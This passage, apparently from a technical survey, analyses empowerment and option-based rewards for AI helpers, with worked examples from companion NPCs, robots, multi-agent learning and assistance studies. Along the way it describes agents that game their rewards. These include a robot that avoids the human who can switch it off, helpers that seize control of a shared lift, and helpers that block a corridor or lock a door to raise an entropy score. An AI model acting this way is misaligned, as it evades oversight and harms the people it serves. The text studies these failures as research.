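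The paper connects the size of the shape to mutual information using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q), which measures how far a probability distribution p is from another, q. It is the score d(a) that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gives each action. Let ρₐ be the distribution over future states after action a, and ρ̄ the average of these distributions, weighted by how often the recipient takes each action. The paper's Remark 3.1 equates mutual information with the largest divergence of any ρₐ from ρ̄. That is wrong in general. Mutual information is the average divergence, as the paper's own definition implies:

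I(A;S₊ | s) = Σ π(a | s) D(ρₐ‖ρ̄)

For example, suppose a recipient at a fork between two rooms goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and its choice determines where it ends up. The divergence is 0.15 bits for going left and 3.32 bits for going right. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.47 bits, which is the correct mutual information. The remark would give the maximum, 3.32 bits, although a choice between two rooms can convey at most 1 bit. The average and the maximum agree only when the recipient's action probabilities achieve the channel capacity, which here means going each way half the time.

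Effective empowerment depends on the recipient's habits as well as on the size of the shape. If the recipient starts choosing left and right equally often, its effective empowerment rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the shape stays the same. A helper could cause this by making the left room less attractive.

### A theorem about average reward

The same paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, relates effective empowerment to reward. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

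√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the discounted total of the recipient's effective empowerment, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. The recipient follows a Boltzmann policy with rationality β, and e is the constant, about 2.718. J is the total discounted reward the recipient earns, averaged over its starting positions and possible goals and scaled so that the maximum is 1.

Rearranging the formula shows that the average reward J is at least (e/β)·√E. If E is 0.25 and β is 10, J is at least 0.14. If β is 100, the minimum falls to 0.014, so for the same effective empowerment, the guaranteed minimum is lower for a more rational recipient.

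The theorem makes two assumptions about goals and the world:

- **Goals are spread evenly over states.** Each goal divides a fixed amount of reward among all the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely. The paper describes the rewards as shifted so that they average zero.
- **Every state can be reached.** Some pair of policies must give every state a positive probability. The proof uses this to conclude that the recipient's position in the distant future does not depend on its current state or action, which is false in a world with one-way doors. An environment that keeps resetting to a random state meets the requirement.

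The proof first shows that, when γ is close to 1, the recipient's actions can reveal no more about its distant future than about its goal, because the goal is what connects the two. It then shows that a Boltzmann recipient's actions reveal much about its goal only if some actions are worth more to it than others. Finally, it bounds this difference in value by the reward the recipient earns.

However, the proof compares only the limits of the two sides as γ approaches 1. If both limits are zero, this does not show which side is larger before the limit. The inequality can fail even in a world with two rooms, where the recipient chooses its next room at every step, rewards average zero, and β is 10. With γ at 0.99, √E is about 0.07 and (β/e)·J is about 0.03, so the inequality fails. With γ at 0.999, the figures are about 0.02 and 0.003, so √E exceeds (β/e)·J by a larger factor as γ moves closer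 to 1.

This happens because a single step matters less to the total reward as γ rises. The recipient then chooses almost at random and earns almost nothing, while √E shrinks more slowly. Without the shift to zero, the inequality holds in this example, but only because picking rooms at random already earns the recipient half of the available reward. As it stands, the theorem therefore seems to me to give little support for using effective empowerment as a stand-in for reward. The paper uses the theorem to motivate a learning algorithm called ESR, whose experimental results do not depend on it.

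Even a corrected theorem would only give a lower bound on the recipient's average reward. A helper could raise that bound from 0.1 to 0.2 while the recipient's actual average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.5. To show that a helper should maximise effective empowerment, one would need evidence that reward rises with it, or at least that the bound is close to what recipients actually earn.

The theorem also averages over goals that look very different from most people's. With 100 states and goals drawn as the theorem assumes, the highest-weighted state gets only about 5% of the total weight on average, before the shift. The chance that any state gets more than half is below one in 10²⁷. A helper could therefore do well on average and still completely fail someone who only wants the apple. The paper warns that empowerment may conflict with goals that limit a person's other options, such as having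 a child, which leaves a family with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday.

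## Whose influence over what should the reward count?

So far, empowerment has meant the recipient's influence over its own future. With two agents there are four such quantities, because either agent's actions can affect either agent's future. Let r stand for the recipient and h for the helper. If Aˣ is a sequence of actions by agent x, and Sʸ is what agent y senses afterwards, the empowerment from x to y is

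E(x→y) = max over p(aˣ) of I(Aˣ; Sʸ)

When x and y are different agents, this is called transfer empowerment. The table shows how a helper tends to behave if it maximises only one of the four.

| Quantity | Whose influence on whom | Behaviour of the helper |
|---|---|---|
| E(r→r) | Recipient on itself | Keeps out of the recipient's way and removes obstacles and threats, but has no reason to stay nearby |
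| E(h→h) | Helper on itself | Protects itself, prefers open space and avoids unpredictable people |
| E(h→r) | Helper on recipient | Stays where it can affect the recipient, and may take control away from it |
| E(r→h) | Recipient on helper | Stays where the recipient can affect it, and responds consistently to what the recipient does |

The four quantities are all different only if the agents sense different things. If both sensed the whole world, Sʳ and Sʰ would be the same, so E(r→r) would equal E(r→h) and E(h→h) would equal E(h→r).

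### Companions in a dungeon

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a computer-controlled companion for video games that would still behave sensibly when the levels or rules changed. The companion is the helper and the player is the recipient. On each turn, the companion takes the action that maximises

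0.5·Ē(r→r) + 0.3·Ē(h→r) + 0.2·Ē(h→h)

where the bar means an average over the situations the action could lead to. The researchers found the weights by experimenting. The companion doesn't learn. It uses a model of the game to predict what could follow each of its actions, treating all the player's moves as equally likely, and then calculates empowerment over two further moves.

The test game was a simple dungeon crawler where characters moved around a grid, shot or waited. Each character sensed its own position, direction and health, and any other characters within two cells. A dead character has zero empowerment, so the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, even when that enemy didn't threaten the companion. The companion also tended to stand diagonally from the player, where it was close but not in the way.

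A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of its room, because a corridor leaves few cells to move to. Adding the transfer term, E(h→r), made it follow the player through the corridor at weights of 0.3 and above. The chosen weight is right at that threshold, and the researchers caution that their settings might not work in another game.

Two problems needed fixes:

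- **Health.** In many games, a wounded character acts as well as a healthy one until it dies. The companion therefore ignored injuries to the player unless it could foresee the player's death within its short horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues had it assume that a character's actions succeed with a probability equal to its remaining share of health, and otherwise have the same result as waiting. For example, a player in the open who can wait or move in four directions has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits at full health and 1 bit at half health.
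- **Trust.** Because the companion considered all the player's actions equally likely, it sometimes fled from the player's line of fire. The fix was to leave out player actions that would probably reduce the companion's own empowerment to zero.

When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first if the player would only be wounded, and sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die. The study observed this behaviour in a few hand-built scenes and did not measure whether the companion helped people win or whether they liked playing with it.

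### Why the direction matters

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed a similar mix for robots that work near people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect itself. Salge and Polani used E(r→r) for protecting the human, E(h→h) for self-protection, and E(r→h), the human's influence on the robot, in place of obedience. The game companion had instead used its own influence on the player.

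Either direction keeps the helper nearby, but Salge and Polani give two reasons to prefer the human's influence on the robot. The first is that control over a shared part of the world can be limited. Suppose a lift serves two floors and each agent has a control panel. If the recipient's panel decides the floor, the recipient has 1 bit of influence and the helper has none. A helper rewarded for its own influence would gain by making its panel override the recipient's. Control is not always limited like this. If a lamp has a switch at each end of a staircase, either agent has 1 bit of influence over the lamp, as long as the other can be relied on not to touch its switch.

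The other reason is that one agent's influence over another can depend on how the other reacts. A person's gesture can change where a robot goes if the robot sees it and responds, and the robot can learn to respond more reliably. The robot's influence over the person depends on the person's reactions, which the robot cannot redesign, and the person should not have to change them.

In one of their simulations, the robot shut down whenever the human came within a fixed distance. The robot's own empowerment fell near the human, because the human could switch it off. E(r→h) was highest in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the human could stop the robot by stepping closer. A robot maximising only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from anyone able to switch it off, while one maximising E(r→h) would stay close enough for them to do so.

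In another simulation, a laser blocked the human's path but could not harm the robot. The human's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, though only if the human was close enough to walk through the gap. When the robot was far from the human, its exact position made no difference to E(r→r), so that term alone did not reward the robot for coming back.

However, E(r→h) measures consistency rather than obedience. A robot that always goes left when the person waves right scores as well as one that goes right, although the person could learn that the signals are reversed. The terms also need weights. If the robot ranked them strictly, as Asimov's laws are, it would almost always find some action that slightly raised the top term, and the other terms would almost never count. The designer must therefore decide how many bits of the robot's own empowerment are worth one bit of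 the person's.

These robots and companions calculated their moves from a model of the world. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a robot to cross a space shared with five simulated people. Its reward gave a weight of 0.75 to the people's empowerment and 0.25 to reaching its target safely. Counting everyone's empowerment is also a proposed remedy for harm to bystanders. People took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, the same as when the robot was invisible to them, so it hardly delayed anyone. They took 10.7 seconds around a robot trained by a leading method without the empowerment term. The empowerment robot itself took 10.9 seconds, and the other robot took 10.6. In a separate test, 30 participants each steered a simulated person past the robots and gave the empowerment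 robot the highest scores for social behaviour.

A 2025 survey, *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, lists this work along with *Give Pedestrian More Choice*, which uses the entropy of people's actions instead of their empowerment.

### What a minus sign does

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion into an enemy by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The new weights were −0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.5 for the enemy's own empowerment and 0.1 for the enemy's influence on the player, with a horizon of three steps.

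With these weights and the ability to shoot, the enemy stayed in its own part of the level and killed the player only if the player entered. When the researchers changed the player's weight to −1 and cut the enemy's own weight to 0.1 or less, the enemy hunted the player down. On a platform surrounded by lava, an enemy that could push shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back. In another level, the enemy stepped on remote triggers to fire turrets at the player.

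The researchers also gave the enemy the power to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, then healed the player enough to survive but not enough to get back to the platform. Being stuck in the lava left the player with little empowerment, while keeping the player alive and controllable added to the enemy's own empowerment. The enemy let the player die when its own empowerment was given less weight.

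The weight on E(h→r) is positive for both the companion and the enemy. The ability to affect another agent is useful for both helping and harming it, so this term does not ensure that a helper will help.

### Rewarding influence over others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. Agent k receives its ordinary reward plus a weighted bonus

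c = Σⱼ D( p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) ‖ p(aʲ | s) )

where D is the KL divergence and the sum runs over the other agents j. The second distribution shows how j would act on average across the actions k might have taken. The bonus is large when k's actual action makes j behave differently from that average. Averaged over many steps, it equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

They tested this in two games where agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Groups with the bonus collected more apples in total than groups without it. In one Cleanup run, the rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could tell from its movements that there were apples outside its own view.

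But influence does not always help the agent being influenced, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a recipient at a fork is equally likely to go left or right, and a helper blocks one path at random. The recipient then takes the other path, so the helper earns a bonus of 1 bit, while the recipient's empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids this problem. The listener learns only from its own ordinary reward and can ignore useless messages, so a speaker must provide useful information to have any influence. Across 100 training conditions per game, agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument depends on repeated contact, since a speaker that lies to a stranger has no future influence to lose. It also doesn't apply to a helper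 that can block doors. In the first experiment by Jaques and colleagues, only some agents received the influence bonus. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) gives it to every agent in the same two games.

### Potential influence in teams

A bonus for actual influence has another drawback. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so agents must keep varying what they do to earn it, even after they have found the best way to do the task. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, rewarded potential influence instead:

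E(k→j) = max over p(aᵏ) of I(Aᵏₜ; Aʲₜ₊₁ | s)

This version of transfer empowerment measures the effect on the other agent's next action, not on what it senses. A speaker that always says "left" has no actual influence in Jaques's sense, but it has potential influence if the listener would have gone right had it heard "right". The researchers added transfer empowerment to the team's ordinary reward to stop teammates from relying on fixed expectations of each other. For larger teams, they also tried joint empowerment, the influence of all the agents' combined actions on the next state.

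In one task, a speaker used only five symbols to guide a listener to one of six landmarks, past obstacles that only the speaker could see. The listener reached the target in 61% of episodes when transfer empowerment was added to a standard method called MADDPG, 41% with MADDPG alone, and 32% with the social influence bonus. In a second task, three agents each had to reach a different landmark. They succeeded 96% of the time with joint empowerment, 90% with transfer empowerment, and 81% with MADDPG alone. In a driving simulation, joint empowerment reduced the collision rate at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%.

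A later study, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022), had more mixed results on three versions of the speaker-listener task. The simple version had a symbol for every landmark, the middle one had too few symbols, and the hard one added obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener. The table shows the listener's average distance from the target and how often it hit obstacles.

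| Task | MADDPG | With transfer empowerment | Social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: distance | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.716 |
| Middle: distance | 0.440 | 0.460 | 0.949 |
| Hard: distance | 0.520 | 0.440 | 1.076 |
| Hard: obstacle hits | 60.3% | 26.6% | 22.0% |

Transfer empowerment helped on the hard task but nearly doubled the distance on the simple one. The 2020 study found a small improvement in distance on a similar simple task, so the effect on simple tasks is uncertain. The results for social influence are also not directly comparable with those for the other two methods, because it trained each agent separately while they trained the agents together.

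In the hard task, the speaker gained nearly perfect control over the listener's movements. The listener loses nothing, because both agents have the same goal and only the speaker knows the target. The same bonus would suit a helper in the listener's role, since the recipient would be directing the helper. But if the recipient were the listener, the bonus would reward making the recipient easier to steer.

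## Can a helper learn this by watching the other agent?

In a small grid world, a helper can learn this by watching, because it needs only a record of which states followed which. Franzmeyer and colleagues (ICLR 2022) trained helpers this way, then moved on to larger games. In two of those, foraging and tag, they calculated the helper's reward directly from the recipient's policy instead of having the helper estimate it. These games therefore test whether the reward leads to good help, but not whether a helper can work out the reward by watching.

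### The helper's objective

The helper learns the policy that maximises the average, over everything that might happen, of

Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ)

where C(sₜ) is the recipient's option measure in the state at time t. It can be the reachable-state count, state entropy or policy entropy. The recipient's own reward does not appear in the formula.

The horizon n is part of C, while the discount factor γ belongs to the helper, so the two can be set separately. With n = 1 and γ = 0.7, the helper's reward depends on the recipient's options at many future moments, but includes only what the recipient can do in one step from each.

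A low discount factor makes it hard to learn any help that takes time to arrange. For example, if the recipient has six cells on its side of the door and nine beyond it, and the horizon is long enough to cover the whole grid, the helper earns 6 per step while the door is shut and 15 per step while it stands on the switch. If the switch is four steps away, going there adds 9γ⁴/(1 − γ) to the helper's discounted return. That is 7.2 with γ at 0.7, but only 0.001 with γ at 0.1, compared with a total return of about 6.7. A learning algorithm can easily miss a difference that small.

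### Subtracting the helper's own variety

The state describes both agents, so its entropy rises when either of them becomes less predictable. Suppose a locked door confines the recipient to one cell. If the helper steps to one of eight cells at random, the state has an entropy of 3 bits, although the recipient is stuck. Suppose the helper instead stands on a switch that opens the door. If the recipient is then equally likely to be in any of four cells, the entropy is 2 bits. A helper rewarded for the entropy of the whole state would therefore move at random and leave the recipient locked in.

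Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by conditioning the measure on what the helper does:

C(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | Aʰ, sₜ)

Here Aʰ is the helper's sequence of actions over the same n steps, and the recipient follows its usual policy. The chain rule for entropy splits this into two terms:

H(Sₜ₊ₙ | Aʰ, sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ, Aʰ | sₜ) − H(Aʰ | sₜ)

The first term is the joint uncertainty about the final state and the helper's actions, and the second is the uncertainty about the helper's actions alone. The helper now earns 3 − 3 = 0 bits for wandering and 2 − 0 = 2 bits for standing on the switch.

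Leaving the helper's position out of the state would also solve this example, but it would not stop a helper from adding variety to the recipient's position. The clumsy helper at the fork, which pushed the recipient into a random room, gave the recipient's position an entropy of 1 bit. The conditioned entropy is zero, because the direction of the push determines where the recipient is. It would be 1 bit if the helper left the recipient alone.

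Conditioning does not remove randomness that comes from somewhere else, such as the recipient's own scrambled controls. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, ran into a similar effect with a single agent. At each step, their agent earns

w₁·H(A | s) + w₂·H(S′ | s, A)

where A is its own action, S′ is the next state, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. In one test, the agent lived in a grid of four rooms, and in one of the rooms every move led to a random neighbouring cell. Raising w₂ increased the agent's attraction to that room, where its actions had no predictable effect.

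The second term of this reward is conditioned on the agent's own action, like Franzmeyer's measure. The first term rewards the agent's own unpredictability, which Franzmeyer and colleagues subtract. With both weights at 1, the two terms add up to the joint entropy of the action and the next state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave an agent control of a fence around a pet. Opening the fence let the pet roam, which raised the state entropy, but the agent had to trade this against the variety of its own actions. Franzmeyer's helper does not face this trade-off because it is not rewarded for varying its own actions.

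If both agents act simultaneously, policy entropy does not need this correction, because the helper's current action cannot affect the recipient's choice at that step.

### From observations to a reward

In the grid worlds, the helper gets from watching to acting in four steps:

1. It records each state and the state that followed.
2. It turns these records into the transition table T, using relative frequencies. If one state followed another in 30 out of 40 observations, the entry is 0.75. To condition on its own actions, the helper assumes that it will stay where it is for the next n steps.
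3. It raises T to the nth power and reads the count or the entropy from the current state's row.
4. It uses the result as its reward in Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values by trial and error.

After each move, Q-learning adjusts the estimated value of the action the helper has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [C + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the reward the helper received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate η sets how much of this difference is added to the estimate. When the helper first steps on the switch and the count rises, only the value of that step changes. On later visits, the increase spreads to the cells that lead to the switch, until the helper heads there from anywhere in the grid.

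The helper cannot know in advance that the switch is useful. It has to step on the switch while exploring and see the recipient go through the door before the table shows the cells beyond as reachable.

The assumption that the helper stays put works well for a switch that it must stand on, but less well for help that involves moving. A helper in the middle of a corridor counts as a permanent obstacle even if it is about to step aside. A helper that could let a person through two doors by pressing two switches in turn gets no credit for the second door until it reaches the second switch.

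Relative frequencies are also unreliable for rare states. If the helper has seen the recipient in a cell only once, the table lists one successor for that cell, so with a horizon of one step the cell seems to offer one option, however open it is. More observation corrects this if the recipient keeps returning, but a helper that steers the recipient away from cells that seem to offer few options will never collect those observations.

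### A door and a dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first mapped the three measures for a recipient moving at random in a grid with no helper. The maps looked similar. Scores were higher in open areas, lower next to walls and lowest in a dead end.

They then trained a recipient with Q-learning to reach an apple while the other agent moved at random. The door sometimes opened, so the recipient learned that heading for the apple could succeed. Next, they froze the recipient's policy and trained the helper. This order matters because a recipient that had always found the door shut might have stopped going near it, and the helper would then have observed little benefit from opening it.

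In the first of two tests, the recipient could reach the apple only if the helper stood on the switch. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, so the recipient needed no help, but the helper could get in its way. The researchers tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and counted a run as a success if the recipient got the apple.

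With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper passed both tests by holding the door open in the first and keeping out of the way in the second. With a short horizon, it did nothing useful about the door at the lower discount factor, and at the higher one it stood at the entrance to the passage and kept the recipient from the apple. The reachable-state count and state entropy led to the same behaviour.

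A simplified layout shows why the helper blocked the passage. A three-cell corridor leads from the middle of one side of a square, nine-cell room to an apple at the far end. The recipient stands in the room next to the corridor. It walks to the apple and stays there if the way is clear, but if the helper stands in the first corridor cell, it waits beside the helper. The recipient makes every other move with a tiny probability, so the count includes all the cells in range.

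| Recipient's position | Count, horizon 1 | Count, horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Room, next to the open corridor | 5 | 12 |
| First corridor cell | 3 | 12 |
| Second corridor cell | 3 | 12 |
| End of the corridor | 2 | 12 |
| Room, next to the blocked corridor | 4 | 9 |

With a horizon of one step, a helper that stays out of the way earns 5, 3 and 3 in the first three steps, then 2 for every step the recipient spends at the apple. A helper that blocks the corridor earns 4 at every step. If γ is 0.7, the discounted totals are 10.9 for staying away and 13.3 for blocking, so the helper blocks. If γ is 0.1, later steps hardly count, and the totals are 5.3 for staying away and 4.4 for blocking, so the helper stays away. With a horizon of 12, the recipient can get back to any cell in the room from the end of the corridor, so standing there doesn't reduce the number of cells it can reach. Blocking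 then removes three cells from that number at every step, so the helper stays away whatever the discount factor.

The horizon the helper needs depends on the layout. In this example, with γ at 0.7, the helper still blocks the corridor when the horizon is three steps and stops when it is four. A longer corridor would need a longer horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend making both the horizon and the discount factor large enough. This works in their grids, but a designer has to know something about the environment to tell what is large enough. The table also becomes a problem in a bigger environment, because its size grows with the square of the number of states.

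They also ran both tests with AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, which estimates empowerment using a simulator of the environment. Their main comparison used horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and AvE failed at least one test at each of them. An appendix covers more horizons:

| AvE's horizon | Opens the door | Leaves the passage clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
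| 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 12 | No | No |

AvE therefore passes both tests at a horizon of two, a setting that the main comparison leaves out. Both methods work in these grids with the right settings and fail with the wrong ones. Franzmeyer's helper is still easier to use in these results, because a long horizon is a fairly safe choice, while AvE works only at one particular value. Franzmeyer's helper also doesn't need a simulator. But two small grids are not enough to show that either method is better in general.

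In most of their experiments, the researchers kept the recipient's policy fixed while the helper learned, so the helper's transition table stayed accurate. A person, by contrast, will change their route after noticing that the door now opens, and the table will then describe their old habits. The researchers let both agents learn at the same time in one other test, also in the grids, so there is no evidence on how a helper copes with a changing recipient in the larger games.

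### Foraging for apples

The next environment was level-based foraging, a standard test of cooperation. Two agents move around a grid and can pick an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair of agents that both earned reward for picking apples. They then froze one as the recipient and replaced its partner with an untrained helper. The helper earned no reward for apples, only for the recipient's policy entropy. It learned with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values.

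They first checked whether policy entropy was related to success. The recipient's entropy averaged 19.1% when it earned little because its partner acted at random, and 55.3% when it earned a lot with a cooperative partner. These percentages are presumably shares of the maximum entropy. One likely reason for the gap is that a recipient whose partner doesn't come can do little but wait beside an apple, while one with a good partner can soon move on to the next.

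This link between entropy and success is not guaranteed. The Boltzmann recipient in the corridor, with β at 10 and an apple two steps ahead, had a policy entropy of 1.28 bits. If a helper permanently locks a door between the recipient and the apple, stepping forward, waiting and stepping back all become worthless. The recipient then picks among them at random, and its policy entropy rises to 1.58 bits, so a helper rewarded for policy entropy would gain by locking the door. The foraging figures show that policy entropy was a good guide to the recipient's success in that game, but another recipient could need a separate check.

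With the trained helper, the recipient collected almost as many apples as it did with a partner that was itself rewarded for apples. This is a strong result, since the helper's reward did not include apples. However, the recipient had already learned to forage with a cooperative partner, so it was ready to use any help it got.

The researchers also computed the helper's reward from the recipient's actual action probabilities, which it would not have with a person, to keep estimation errors from affecting the result. A helper that had to estimate these probabilities by watching would face the problem of rare states again, and in a large game most states are rare. It would need a model that generalises from similar situations, and mistakes in that model would cause errors in its reward.

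Yang and colleagues describe Franzmeyer's measure as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on an agent's states, not its actions. The reachable-state count and state entropy do depend only on states, but the policy entropy used to reward the helpers in foraging and tag depends on actions.

### Protecting an agent in a game of tag

The tag game has continuous positions instead of a grid. Pursuers chase the recipient and earn reward for catching it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the pursuers and the recipient first, froze them, and then added three helpers. Each helper's reward was the entropy of the recipient's policy, again computed from the actual policy, minus a small penalty for leaving the playing area. The helpers learned to protect the recipient from the pursuers.

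With these helpers, the pursuers caught the recipient less often than with helpers that moved at random or with supervised helpers, whose reward depended directly on whether the recipient was caught. The researchers' explanation for the advantage over supervised helpers is that policy entropy gave feedback at every step, while supervised helpers got feedback only when a catch happened. If so, the result shows the value of frequent feedback, but is little evidence on whether options are a better aim than the recipient's reward. A fairer comparison would also give the supervised helpers frequent feedback, for example by rewarding them for the distance between the recipient and the nearest pursuer.

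The set-up also made protection easier. The pursuers had learned to chase before there were any helpers and could not observe them during the game, so they had no chance to learn a way around the helpers. Pursuers that could see the helpers and kept learning would be a harder test.

### Sharing resources

The fourth environment was about sharing resources, and here the researchers compared failure rates:

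| Helper | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.336 |
| Supervised | 0.081 |
| Rewarded for the recipient's options | 0.071 to 0.082, depending on the measure |

Supervision and all the option measures reduced failures by about three quarters compared with random action. The best option measure had a slightly lower failure rate than the supervised helper, but the gap is no larger than the spread among the option measures, so it is weak evidence that rewarding options works better. The experiment also provides little basis for choosing among the option measures.

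### An unsuccessful attempt to reuse the method

An anonymous project report, *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), tested Franzmeyer's reward in a different grid and got much worse results. A wall with two doors separated the recipient from its goal, and there was only one key. The helper saw the grid as a small image with the goal hidden. Most goals in training were in the top row.

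After a million training steps, the helper rewarded for options had learned almost nothing. Episodes still lasted close to the limit of 1,000 steps, which means the recipient was hardly ever reaching its goal. A helper trained on the recipient's distance from its goal did learn to help, even though the helper could not see where the goal was. The recipient succeeded in six of ten test episodes with goals mostly in the top row, but in none of another ten with goals mostly in the bottom row.

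The second helper's failure shows why a reward that ignores goals is attractive. Training on skewed goals had taught the helper to serve the common goals and neglect the rest. A reward for options should not have this bias, because a door to the bottom row adds as many options as a door to the top. The project addressed the bias differently, by replaying the rare goals more often during training. With this change, the recipient succeeded in 40% of episodes with goals mostly in the top row and 70% of those with goals mostly in the bottom row.

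The failure of the option reward is hard to interpret. The researchers found it surprising and suspected a fault in their implementation. They do not say which option measure or horizon they used, and in Franzmeyer's grids a poor choice of horizon alone turned a useful helper into a useless or harmful one. The task was also harder to learn by exploration than the original door task. There, the recipient's options grow as soon as the helper opens the door by standing on a switch. In this grid, someone has to fetch the key and use it on a door before any new cells become reachable. With a short horizon, the option reward would barely change until then, while the distance to the goal changes with every step the recipient takes. The option reward gave the more frequent feedback in tag, but here the distance to the goal probably did.

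## Does it work better than guessing the person's goal?

Rewarding a helper for the person's options works better than goal inference when the list of possible goals is too long or leaves out the true goal, and worse when the list is short and correct. Most of the evidence comes from Du and colleagues, whose method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), was to their knowledge the first to successfully assist real users with the idea behind empowerment. They compared AvE directly with goal inference only in a simulated grid. In their test with people, both copilots had to work out the goal from the pilot's inputs, and one also received a bonus for the pilot's options.

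### The reward and its shortcut

The helper in AvE learns from the reward

R = R₀ + c · E

where E is an estimate of the person's empowerment, c is a weight of zero or more, and R₀ covers everything else the designer wants, such as avoiding collisions.

Computing E exactly takes too long when a person is waiting for help, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a cheaper score in their user study:

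1. Start from the current state and simulate a fixed number of random actions.
2. Record the final state.
3. Repeat this several times and use the variance of the final states as the score.

They checked this score on a simulated pendulum whose empowerment was already known. The score and the empowerment were both highest when the pendulum was upright, where a small push can send it either way.

The score has two sources, which the standard formula for variance separates:

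Var(S) = Var(E[S | A]) + E[Var(S | A)]

Here S is the final state, A is the sequence of actions, and E[ ] means an average. The first term is the spread that the actions cause, and the second is the spread due to chance. If chance adds the same amount everywhere, it doesn't affect which state scores higher, so Du and colleagues assume that the amount is equal everywhere. They also assume that it is small compared with the effect of the actions.

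The variance shortcut can rank situations in the wrong order when some are noisier than others. Suppose a person on firm ground can step one metre left or right. Random steps give a variance of 1, and the person has 1 bit of empowerment. On a patch of ice, the person slides three metres left or right at random, whatever they try to do. The variance is 9 and their empowerment is zero, so a helper using the shortcut would steer them onto the ice. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked about a similar case, in which a wheelchair can take its occupant over a pedestrian crossing or straight through traffic, which offers a greater variety of outcomes.

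Variance also measures how spread out a person's options are rather than how many there are. A person who can reach only two points ten metres apart scores 25. A person who can reach those two points and nine more spaced evenly between them scores only 10, even though their empowerment is higher, at 3.46 bits instead of 1.

### Moving blocks out of the way

In the grid experiment, a simulated person tries to reach a goal but cannot move the surrounding heavy blocks. The helper can move a block to any free neighbouring cell. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal.

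The goal-inference helper starts with a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves. Du and colleagues tested it with two-goal lists that included or omitted the true goal, and with a list of every cell in the grid. The empowerment helper uses 1,000 simulated random sequences of moves instead of a list of goals, and takes the logarithm of the number of different final states.

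The table shows the results of 100 trials per condition. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, two candidates including the true one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
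| Infers goal, two candidates without the true one | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance shortcut | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no more evidence about where they wanted to go, and neither made progress for the rest of the trial. The empowerment helper avoids this deadlock because a block next to the person takes away one of their moves, so the helper is rewarded for moving it away. The variance shortcut measures this loss of moves less accurately and occasionally left a block on the goal.

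A better model of the person could break some of these deadlocks, because waiting is evidence about the goal. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 20% chance that the goal is under the block, and a person waits 90% of the time if the goal is there and 10% of the time if it is elsewhere. The probability rises to 69% after the person waits once and to 95% after a second wait. The 50% success rate with every cell as a candidate therefore reflects the paper's way of inferring goals, and a reviewer complained that the paper did not explain exactly how it worked. A better model of the person would not help when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates.

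The grid also suits empowerment unusually well. The person begins trapped, so reaching almost any goal requires clearing a way out, which the empowerment helper does anyway. Another reviewer pointed out that in both of the paper's environments, more reachable states directly improve the chance of reaching the goal.

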